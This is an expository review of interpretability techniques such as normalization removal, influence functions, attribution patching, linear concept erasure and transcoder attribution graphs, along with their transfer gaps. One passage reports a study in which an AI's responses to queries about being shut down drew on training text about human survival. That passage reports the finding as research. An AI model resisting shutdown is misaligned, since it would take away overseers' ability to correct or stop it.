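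The average gap also did not predict the worst case. On OpenWebText, GPT-2 XL had a smaller gap than GPT-2 Small, yet XL was the model with losses in the millions. Bounding the transfer gap for every input would require a limit on how large the residual stream can become without normalization, and none of these experiments attempts to establish one.

### From the altered model back to the original

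Baroni and colleagues suggest that researchers can study their models either as language models in their own right or as stand-ins for the original GPT-2. They advise caution with the second use because the models' internals are similar, but not identical, to GPT-2's.

The same confidence neurons stand out in the original, control and altered models, with the same large weights and the same tiny direct effect on the logits. In the altered model they do nothing measurable, but someone who inspected only the weights would conclude that they do the same job in all three.

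The altered models also process the first token of a text differently. In GPT-2 Medium with normalization, the vector at the first position grows from a length of about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, far longer than the vectors at other positions. Without normalization, its length stays between about 300 and 500. Many attention heads direct much of their attention to the first token when their usual function does not apply. The share of heads that gave it at least 30% of their attention fell from 55% with normalization to 45% without it. An explanation of this pattern based on the altered model might therefore not hold for the original.

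Another common practice is to train small models without normalization from the start. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) does this to study how attention and MLP layers divide up arithmetic tasks. It then repeats the comparison with RMSNorm, a variant of layer normalization that doesn't subtract the mean. The qualitative patterns persist, but the differences between architectures shrink. Repeating the comparison takes little compute for small models, and it shows which conclusions still hold with normalization and which effects change in size.

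Formal proofs about altered models need the same care. Neel Somani's *Towards Verifiable Transformers* also removes normalization from a model the size of GPT-2, raising its loss by only 0.0087, then verifies on 1,280 listed prompts a circuit that closes quotation marks. Somani states that the proof applies to the altered and recalibrated model, not the unmodified one.

### Normalization and very large activations in newer models

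The removal experiments used GPT-2, a 2019 model. Studies of newer architectures suggest that their normalization scale does more than adjust confidence at the output. Many language models have a few coordinates in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that models use these outliers to shrink all the other coordinates through RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. For example, RMSNorm leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, but in (1, 1, 1, 9) it shrinks each 1 to about 0.22.

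Deleting an outlier therefore removes that coordinate and makes the others larger. In the example, replacing the 9 with 0 raises each of the remaining entries from 0.22 to 1.15. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two effects in models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less compute. The experiment deletes four of the largest coordinates at the input to every ordinary attention layer, once with normal rescaling and once with the scale frozen at its value before the deletion.

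In a model with 340 million parameters, the effect of freezing the scale depended heavily on the task. On SWDE, a test of extracting facts from web pages, the intact model scored 30.5%. Deleting the outliers reduced this to 2.3% with normal rescaling, but only to 29.7% with the scale frozen. Almost all of the damage came from rescaling, so an analyst who froze the scale would have concluded that the outliers hardly matter for this task. On FDA, a similar test with documents, the intact model scored 38.3%, and freezing the scale raised the score after deletion only from 2.3% to 7.0%. In a larger model, freezing the scale made the damage worse, lowering the average score after deletion from 28.9% to 22.3%. The error from a frozen scale can therefore differ in both direction and size between models, so a correction measured on one model may not work for another.

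## Experiments that compare linear approximations with the real change

Freezing the normalization scale makes one component of a network linear. Researchers also linearize whole networks because a linear approximation can predict the effects of thousands of changes from a few runs. They can check a prediction by making the change and measuring the result. This gives the transfer gap for the cases tested but doesn't bound it for others.

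### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would differ if one example had been missing from its training data. Retraining without the example measures this difference directly, but doing so for every example takes far too much computation.

Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, as a function of the weights θ, and let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z. Reducing the weight of z by ε gives the objective

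Q(θ, ε) = J(θ) − ε L(z, θ)

When ε is 1/N, z drops out completely. Let θ(ε) be the weights that minimize Q, so θ* = θ(0) is the original model. The gradient of Q is zero at θ(ε) for every small ε, so its derivative with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0 this gives

H · dθ/dε − ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J at θ*. Solving for dθ/dε and extending the straight line to ε = 1/N gives the estimate:

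θ(1/N) ≈ θ* + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The dot product of this change with the gradient of the loss on a test example predicts how much that loss would change.

For example, suppose the model is a single number θ and the loss is ½(θ − y)², so training finds the mean of the data. With ninety-nine 0s and one 10, the mean is 0.1. The gradient for the 10 is −9.9 and the Hessian H is 1, so the linear estimate of the mean without the 10 is 0.1 − 9.9/100 = 0.001, while the true value is 0.

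The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions, but neural networks generally don't. In practice, researchers replace H with a similar matrix that has no negative eigenvalues, add a damping term λ to make it invertible, and compute the inverse only approximately. In "Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile" (2020), Basu and colleagues found that the resulting estimates often failed to predict the effect of retraining.

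### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the estimates track a different object well. They named it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the weights θ that minimize

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

Here θₛ stands for the weights at the point where training stopped, and f(θ, xᵢ) is the network's prediction for training input xᵢ. Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far a prediction y has moved from the original prediction yₛ. If tᵢ is the correct label, then

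Dᵢ(y, yₛ) = L(y, tᵢ) − L(yₛ, tᵢ) − ∇L(yₛ, tᵢ) · (y − yₛ)

For the squared error ½(y − t)², this simplifies to ½(y − yₛ)², and the label cancels out.

The PBRF starts from the trained model and raises its loss on z, while keeping its weights and its predictions on the training data close to what they were. Retraining without z instead starts from the initial weights and fits the labels of all the other examples.

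Bae and colleagues split the difference between retraining and the computed estimate into five parts:

- The warm-start gap arises because a network has many good solutions. Retraining from the initial weights can reach a different one from retraining that starts at θₛ.
- The proximity gap comes from the damping term, which acts as a penalty for moving away from θₛ.
- The non-convergence gap arises because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Further training changes the model even if no example is missing.
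- The linearization error comes from following a straight line instead of the PBRF itself.
- The solver error comes from the approximate inverse.

The first three parts separate retraining from the PBRF, and the last two separate the PBRF from the estimate. To measure them, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples from each dataset, one at a time. The table shows the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training data:

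| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MLP, Fashion MNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20 image classifier, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

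Linearization adds almost no error in most of these networks. The exception is the transformer, the closest of these models to a modern language model. Its linearization error is larger, but still only about a sixth of the smallest of the first three gaps.

Bae and colleagues also compared predicted changes in test loss with the changes they obtained in other ways. These are the correlations for five networks trained on MNIST:

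| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The estimates are nearly useless for predicting the results of retraining, but they correlate strongly with the PBRF. The agreement is weaker for some rankings. For LeNet, the rank correlation is only 0.52, so a few examples with large effects may account for much of the 0.93 correlation.

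Part of the mismatch between the influence estimates and retraining has little to do with the missing example. In one variant, Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the trained weights, once with all the data and once without the example, and took the difference between the two results. This cancels most of the effect of longer training. For the MLP on MNIST, the correlation with the influence estimates rose from 0.21 to 0.73.

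Stronger damping (a larger λ) makes the linear approximation and the solver more accurate but increases the proximity gap. A user who raises λ may therefore get a better estimate of a quantity that is further from the result of retraining. Widening the network reduced the linearization error, as expected from neural tangent kernel theory.

### Removing groups of examples

Developers often want to know the effect of removing many examples, such as everything from one source. The standard estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. In the example with the mean, this sum is (N − k)/N times the true change when k of N examples are removed. The estimate for removing 30% of the data is therefore 30% too small, even though the estimate for a single example is nearly exact. In an MLP, Bae and colleagues found that the linearization error rose sharply as they removed more data,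 and the warm-start gap also grew.

The sum is too small in this example because H still includes the curvature (the second derivatives) of the removed examples. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) subtract an approximation of that curvature, which makes the estimate for the mean exact. They also split each group into two clusters of examples with similar estimated effects and give each cluster its own weight, because members of a group can push the model in opposite directions and a plain sum hides this.

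They tested the method on three models, using R² to measure how closely the predicted changes in loss matched the PBRF (1 is a perfect match). With the curvature correction but no clusters, the median R² was 0.891 for a logistic regression that had lost 30% of its training data and 0.965 for an image classifier that had lost 1%. Using two clusters raised these figures to 0.945 and 0.975. The plain sum ranked the groups accurately but had a lower R² on all three models.

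The error tended to be larger when effects varied more among the members of a group. This could help users spot unreliable estimates, but Choi and colleagues point out that their measures of variation do not bound the error. They also compared every estimate with the PBRF, so even an R² near 1 does not show that the method predicts retraining.

### Uses of the proximal Bregman response

Many uses of influence functions don't require predicting what retraining would do. For example, Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the examples in a small MNIST training set, then ranked the examples by how much each one influenced the model's loss on that same example. Checking the top 20% of the PBRF ranking found over 80% of the mislabelled examples, and the influence function ranking also did far better than checking at random.

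A more recent use is activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by shifting its internal vectors while it runs. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) uses influence scores to give more weight to examples that strongly express the target concept, and interprets the scores in terms of the PBRF. Its method outperformed earlier methods of the same type at reducing toxicity, inducing concepts and increasing truthfulness. These results support using the scores to choose examples, whether or not they predict the effect of retraining.

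Dixon and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Grosse and colleagues also applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, far too large to retrain once per example. When the query was about an AI being shut down, training examples about human survival had a strong influence, despite sharing few words with the query. Such a finding can suggest where a behaviour comes from.

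It doesn't establish that the behaviour would disappear if developers had left those examples out. Answering that would require retraining, as would finding out how a model would behave if it had never seen a particular person's data. The PBRF is a poor substitute for retraining because it is designed to keep the new model close to the old one. A network trained from the start on different data could find a very different solution.

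Retraining is an imperfect standard too, because its result also depends on the initial weights and the length of training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of one example. This is a good reason to prefer the PBRF for finding influential examples, but a weaker reason to prefer it for predicting what a change to the training data would do.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching uses a linear approximation to estimate the effect of changing an activation (a value or vector that a network computes as it runs). Nanda illustrates it in *Attribution Patching* with GPT-2 Small and the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The correct next word is "Mary". In a "corrupted" version of the prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the correct next word is "John".

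Activation patching is a way to find where the model stores the relevant information. A researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and replaces one activation with its value from the original, "clean" prompt. If the logit for "Mary" then rises sharply relative to the logit for "John", the activation contains information that determines the answer. The method needs a separate run for every activation.

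Attribution patching replaces these runs with a first-order approximation. If f is the difference between the two logits and a is the activation, the estimated effect is

f(x_corr; a ← a_clean) − f(x_corr) ≈ ∇ₐf(x_corr) · (a_clean − a_corr)

Two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give this estimate for every activation at once. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster for all the attention heads in GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt.

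The approximation fails when the slope at the starting point is a poor guide to the full change. With two positions to attend to, an attention weight is a sigmoid function of the difference between their scores. If a replacement moves this difference from −5 to 5, the weight rises from 0.007 to 0.993. The slope at −5 is about 0.0066, so the linear estimate of the increase is 0.066, while the true increase is 0.987. If the difference moves from 0 to 10, the estimate is 2.5, while the true increase is 0.5.

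Nanda considers underestimates more serious than overestimates. The method is meant for exploration, and researchers can test its top candidates with real activation patching, which would expose an overestimate. But they might never test an important component whose estimated effect is close to zero.

Interactions between features also cause errors. Suppose the output is the product of two features, and a replacement changes both from 0 to 1. The output rises from 0 to 1, but the linear estimate of the change is 0 because changing either feature alone has no effect. These errors are most likely to matter for large activations, such as the entire residual stream at one position, which contain many features. In Nanda's experiments, the approximation worked well for the outputs of attention heads and most layers, but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP layer.

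### Removing the suspected cause of the error

Nanda also suspected that layer normalization causes errors in the linear estimate. Suppose a replacement changes the residual stream from (1, 0) to (0, 1), normalization scales vectors to length 1, and f is the second coordinate of the normalized vector minus the first. The true change in f is 2. At (1, 0), a small change in the first coordinate has no effect on f because normalization cancels it. The linear estimate therefore counts only the change in the second coordinate and gives 1. Without normalization, the estimate would be 2.

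In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing attribution patching with real activation patching in the original GPT-2 Small, the version without layer normalization, and the fine-tuned control. They used 480 prompts like the one about John and Mary, with different names, places and objects. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where the approximation was known to be poor.

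For each layer, Baroni and colleagues summed the absolute errors over all positions, then subtracted the total for the model without normalization from the total for the control. A positive difference would mean that removing normalization had reduced the error. The average difference across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so accuracy did not improve. They conclude that other nonlinear parts of the transformer are the likely cause of the errors.

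Removing normalization eliminated the error in direct logit attribution because the final normalization is the only nonlinear step on the direct path from a component to the logits. A change to the residual stream in an earlier layer also passes through later attention patterns and MLPs, which are nonlinear with or without normalization. Correcting for normalization alone would probably have left most of the error for such a change.

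The test covers only one task in one small model, and fine-tuning may have changed how that model uses its other nonlinear parts. It is still good evidence that normalization was not the main source of error in this case. The theoretical argument about normalization is correct, but it did not show how much of the error normalization caused.

### Linear concept erasure

Linear concept erasure is a method for removing information about a concept, such as gender, from a network's internal vectors. *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", gives two purposes for it: to stop a classifier from using a protected attribute, and to learn how much a model relies on a concept by seeing what changes without it.

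Suppose each vector x belongs to a class that represents the concept. The paper proves that if all classes have the same mean vector, no linear predictor b + Wx can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss function. The converse also holds. The proof of the first part has three steps:

- For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction.
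- For a linear predictor, the average prediction over a class equals the prediction at the class mean.
- If the means coincide, this prediction is the same for every class, so a constant predictor could do at least as well.

LEACE makes the means coincide by applying

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean, W is now a matrix that rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions, and W⁺ is its pseudoinverse. P projects onto the directions in which the rescaled data correlate with the concept. This map changes the vectors least, in mean squared distance, of all linear maps with an added constant that make the means coincide.

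The theorem is about linear predictors, but neural networks and attackers can use nonlinear ones. Suppose x has two independent coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the concept is their product. The positive class consists of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the negative class of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the covariance between x and the concept is zero. P is therefore zero, and LEACE leaves every vector unchanged.

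Multiplying the coordinates then reveals the concept exactly. A network can do this with two ReLU neurons, because

x₁x₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1

Even the guarantee about linear predictors covers only convex losses, and the error rate is not convex. The rule "positive if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1", which is linear apart from its threshold, can therefore classify three of the four points correctly without contradicting the theorem. A linear probe trained to minimize a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, would output a constant and appear to confirm that the concept is gone.

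### Information that remains after erasure

Real data can also retain information after erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies hospitals that share vectors computed from chest X-rays instead of the images. The hospitals want recipients to be able to detect a collapsed lung, but not whether the patient had a chest tube. The paper includes nonlinear attackers in its tests because, as it notes, nonlinear predictors such as MLPs may recover an attribute after LEACE. It adds that LEACE's guarantee holds for the data used to calculate the eraser, but not automatically for new patients.

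Even linear information about the tube can remain among patients with the same diagnosis. Let m₁ and m₀ be the mean vectors, after erasure, of patients with and without a collapsed lung. Suppose that 80% of patients with a tube and 20% of those without one have a collapsed lung. If patients with and without a tube had the same mean within each diagnosis, their overall means would differ by 0.6(m₁ − m₀). But LEACE makes the overall means equal. So either m₁ equals m₀ and the linear signal for the diagnosis is gone, or patients with and without a tube still have different means within at least one diagnosis.

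He and colleagues found that after LEACE was applied, an attacker could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. Information about the hidden attribute also remained within groups in all four image models they tested on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. Their alternative method makes the means equal separately for each diagnosis. With this method, linear classifiers regained most of the accuracy on the diagnosis that they had lost with LEACE, while the leakage stayed close to LEACE's level. The method's guarantee also covers only linear predictors.

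### What defenders of linear erasure expect from it

*LEACE* argues that nonlinear methods may not be necessary to erase a concept from neural networks, because the networks seem to represent many features along linear directions. It does not present linear predictors as a model of every possible attacker. The paper also introduces concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer, and uses it to measure how much language models rely on part-of-speech information. Keeping the edits small matters in such an experiment, because larger edits could harm the model for unrelated reasons.

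Whether this defence works depends on what kind of predictor uses the vectors. If it is a linear model trained with a convex loss, the theorem bounds the right quantity on the data used for fitting. In an interpretability experiment, a large change in behaviour is evidence that the model used linearly available information. If behaviour doesn't change, the model may not need the concept, or it may obtain it nonlinearly. For privacy, the attacker chooses the predictor, so a guarantee that covers only linear predictors is too weak.

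The same limits apply to some forms of steering. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering to erase a concept is a special case of LEACE when the internal vectors have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. The example with the product meets both conditions. A steering vector based on the difference between the class means would be zero there, so steering would leave the concept fully available to the next MLP.

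## Case studies and worst-case tests of replacement models

A linear approximation of a network becomes exact if a researcher replaces or freezes every nonlinear part. Interpretability researchers come close to this when they trace how a large language model produced a particular answer. They replace the MLPs with an interpretable network fitted to imitate them, freeze the attention patterns, and study this replacement model instead of the original.

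### Attribution graphs

MLP neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A transcoder is a much wider network trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. A penalty during training keeps most of the transcoder's units, called features, at zero on any given token. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

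Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a(ℓ) and the predicted MLP output ŷ(ℓ) are:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

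JumpReLU outputs zero up to a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The team trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models.

When the largest transcoder replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong and easy ones on which it was more than 80% confident. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt they study. They add the transcoder's errors on that prompt back as constants and freeze the attention patterns and normalization scales. The corrected model's output on that prompt then exactly matches the original's.

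The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. If a_s is the activation of feature s, and w(s→t) is the total weight of all linear paths from s to feature t, then the effect of s on t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

and all the effects on t add up exactly to its input. An attribution graph draws these effects as edges between prompt tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs. For example, given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and pass through features that promote each word's first letter.

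### Exact outputs and approximate mechanisms

The corrected model matches the original on the chosen prompt by construction. It would match even if the transcoder always output zero, because the error terms would supply the whole output. Researchers therefore need to know how much of the graph runs through features, and whether the original model responds to changes as the graph predicts.

The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that flows along paths without error terms. The completeness score is more lenient and measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while ordinary transcoders, which each cover one layer, scored 0.37 and 0.78. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports smaller advantages for its own cross-layer design, averaging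 0.04 for replacement and 0.008 for completeness over 100 prompts.

An average can hide prompts on which the method fails completely. In one case, Haiku refused an obfuscated request to write malware. Almost all the nodes at the obfuscated words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder probably did badly because the text was unlike its training data, but such unusual prompts are often the ones a safety team wants to understand.

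The team made the same change inside the corrected model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, and the differences compounded from layer to layer. The size of the effects was less accurate than their direction, which the researchers suspect is due to the frozen normalization scales. Larger transcoders matched the original's next token more often but did somewhat worse on this test.

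The graphs are still useful for forming hypotheses. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues also tested the main claims of their case studies by intervening on the original model, but they typically changed several features at once and reported the layer where the effect was largest. These tests are therefore better evidence for a coarse account of the mechanism than for individual edges.

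### How a transcoder can learn a different mechanism

Training rewards a transcoder for accurate outputs and few active features, but neither goal requires it to compute the outputs the way the MLP does. In an example from a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, an MLP computes the absolute values of two numbers, using one active neuron for each. If the input (3, −2) is very common in the training data, a transcoder can use one active feature instead of two by learning a feature that is active only around this input and outputs (3, 2). That feature has memorized the right answer instead of computing absolute values.

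The post also gives a reason for optimism. A transcoder has to match the original after every step, which limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the original's. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory contents agree after every operation are probably running the same algorithm.

Cross-layer transcoders weaken this protection because one feature can write to many layers. Suppose a model computes p in one layer and then derives q from p in the next. A cross-layer transcoder can write both p and q from a single early feature, so it needs one active feature instead of two. The graph then has no edge from p to q. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of shortcut in a small Boolean model whose true circuit is known.

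Ameisen and colleagues noticed something similar in a real model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from ordinary transcoders contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapses into the first layer. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it omits an interaction shown in the ordinary graph, where Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other.

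Testing on unfamiliar inputs would expose many such shortcuts, though perhaps not all. In a LessWrong discussion of the Boolean results, one participant points out that two circuits could multiply numbers in different ways and still agree on every input. The difference would matter to someone who wants to know the mechanism, but not to someone who only needs to bound the output.

Reconstruction error can also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoders with a much simpler replacement, which keeps the most active neurons in each MLP and sets the rest to zero. At first the pruned MLPs did worse on every measure. After the researchers fitted one linear map to each pruned MLP's output, the model's predictions were closer to the original's in KL divergence than they were with transcoders, even though the pruned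 MLPs still had substantially higher reconstruction error than the transcoders.

Many of the transcoder features tested were close copies of single neurons, and these were the most reproducible. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in a second transcoder trained from a different random seed, and about 7,600 of those were neuron copies. The remaining features also matched the MLP's first-order response to small input changes less well. A graph that relies on them may therefore describe one transcoder more than the language model. Transcoders have an advantage over neurons for very specific concepts. For 75.6% of the two-word phrases tested, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase itself, while the best neuron almost never did.

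### Frozen attention in "Aunt Sally"

Freezing attention hides why a model attends to one word rather than another, and better transcoders would not fix this. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completed with "Sally". The attribution graph has direct edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which show that the model copied the name but not why it attended to that word.

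Researchers already knew a likely explanation from smaller models. Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current word, here "Aunt", and copy what came after it. But the QK circuit does that search, and the graph treats the result as a constant.

The omission is worse with a multiple-choice question. Haiku had to pick the year the Second World War ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865, and correctly answered B. The graph traces this answer back to the letter B in the list of options, but omits the important step of how the model recognized 1945 as correct and directed its attention accordingly. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless". The arithmetic in these graphs is right, but it only describes what the attention heads copied, given where they attended.

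### QK attributions

A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing QK circuit. They first trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate the residual stream as a sum of a few active features. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so it splits into one term for each pair of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_QK gⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

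Here fᵢ and gⱼ are the feature vectors at the query and key positions, aᵢ and bⱼ are their activations, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. For example, if two features have activations 2 and 3 and their vectors interact with strength 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph, so researchers know which scores to examine.

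In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads had high scores partly because of a feature on "Sally" for the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the keys of the most important heads and left the rest of the input to those heads unchanged. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

In the multiple-choice example, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The team suppressed the feature on option B and added it to option A or C, which changed the model's answer in line with this explanation. These interventions are good evidence about what caused this answer because they change the original model instead of a replacement.

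The method also revealed mechanisms that were hidden when attention was frozen. Haiku used much the same kinds of features on the word "banana" whether it was asked if a banana is yellow or if a banana is red, but different heads carried the information. Some heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and others when it didn't. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to turn the answer from yes to no.

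Several parts of the explanation are still missing. QK attributions explain the score of one position, but the softmax turns scores into weights by comparing positions. Suppose "Sally" scores 5 and has one competitor. "Sally" gets 88% of the attention if the competitor scores 3, but only 12% if the competitor scores 7. The same feature pairs explain the 5 in both cases. A researcher can inspect the competitor's score too, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the competitors that matter.

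Other heads can also compensate for a change. To alter the model's behaviour, the team had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, fewer than half as many were enough. Freezing attention patterns can therefore make a small group of heads look more decisive than it is when the whole model can respond. The team also could not determine where the "correct answer" features came from, because error terms obscured their inputs from other tokens.

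### Replacing attention, or tracing the original

One way to include the QK circuit is to build an interpretable replacement for the attention layer as well. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes an attempt at Anthropic to imitate an attention layer with a wide layer of simpler heads. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the team could not solve some training problems. In a related experiment, forcing each attention feature to use a single head required two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, which suggests that models spread some behaviours across several heads.

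*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, another replacement, this time for attention. A team at Fudan University has combined Lorsa with transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now offers the resulting graphs, which include the feature pairs that explain each attention feature. Lorsa's developers acknowledge that several of its heads share one QK circuit, so each head may not be understandable separately. Most of the heads they trained were also inactive. A replacement for attention brings the QK circuit into the graph, but it is another fitted component with its own transfer gap.

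ACC++, from Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, needs no replacement model. To explain why a head attends from one token to another, it works as follows:

- It splits the head's QK matrix into separate directions with a singular value decomposition.
- It splits the output of every earlier component along these directions, which gives a list of candidate signals.
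- It estimates how much each signal contributes to the attention weight after the softmax, so competition between positions counts.
- It removes the strongest signals, one at a time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold.
- It repeats the process for the heads that produced those signals.

An earlier version of ACC++ used a linear stand-in for the softmax and defined signals less precisely. On sentences like Nanda's example with John and Mary, it found circuits in Gemma-2 2B averaging 688 components and 7,086 connections. ACC++ reduced these averages to 87 components and 215 connections, and the smaller circuits still account for the attention decisions. Because ACC++ changed both the softmax treatment and the signal definition, the comparison doesn't isolate the error from the linear stand-in.

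Smaller circuits can still be hard to understand. An automated test found a meaningful short description for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The removal step also measures only whether one head would still attend to the same token. Other heads might compensate, so Franco and colleagues separately removed some signals from the running model, which often affected its answers.

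### Attention heads outside the case study

An explanation that holds on one prompt may describe only a small part of what a component does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) re-examined the head that selected the right answer in the multiple-choice example, this time on ordinary text. None of its strongest responses involved multiple-choice questions. The head seems to have the broader function of finding content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat.

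Another head links the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". Individual QK attributions suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the team tested each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Even an exact attribution on a single example could not have revealed this limit.

Simple test sentences can mislead in the same way. The researchers studied an attention head that seems to attend to the odd one out. In 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country when one was foreign, the head gave the foreign city the most attention 98% of the time. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text, and the researchers think they have found only part of what the head does. They also studied one pair of tokens at a time, so they would miss any rule that depends on competition in the softmax,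 such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B".

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simplification that works on familiar data also works elsewhere. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

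The trained models have two layers, and the second layer's attention head finds the matching bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified this head's queries and keys by projecting them onto the few directions in which they varied most on training data. With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns seen in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

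The original and its simplified versions also differed at greater depths, where the original was about 75% accurate. A version with eight directions failed on many brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly. The simplified vectors seem to preserve coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but lose finer distinctions that the model needs for unfamiliar strings. Anyone who judged the original by its simplified version would underestimate how well the original generalizes.

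A different simplification caused the opposite mistake. The second-layer head puts nearly all its attention on one bracket, so the team replaced its softmax with hard attention to the highest-scoring position. This worked well on seen and unseen patterns of normal depth. On deeper strings, the simplified model was slightly more accurate than the original, because the original sometimes gives the right bracket the highest score but spreads too much attention over others, an error the simplified head cannot make.

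The researchers then trained larger models to predict the next character in Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplifying a head's queries and keys changed more predictions in the unfamiliar languages than in Java. The gaps were largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Reducing one head from 64 directions to 16 lowered agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on another language. This head appears to be an induction head, like those behind the "Aunt Sally" example. More deeply nested Java code showed no clear gap, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

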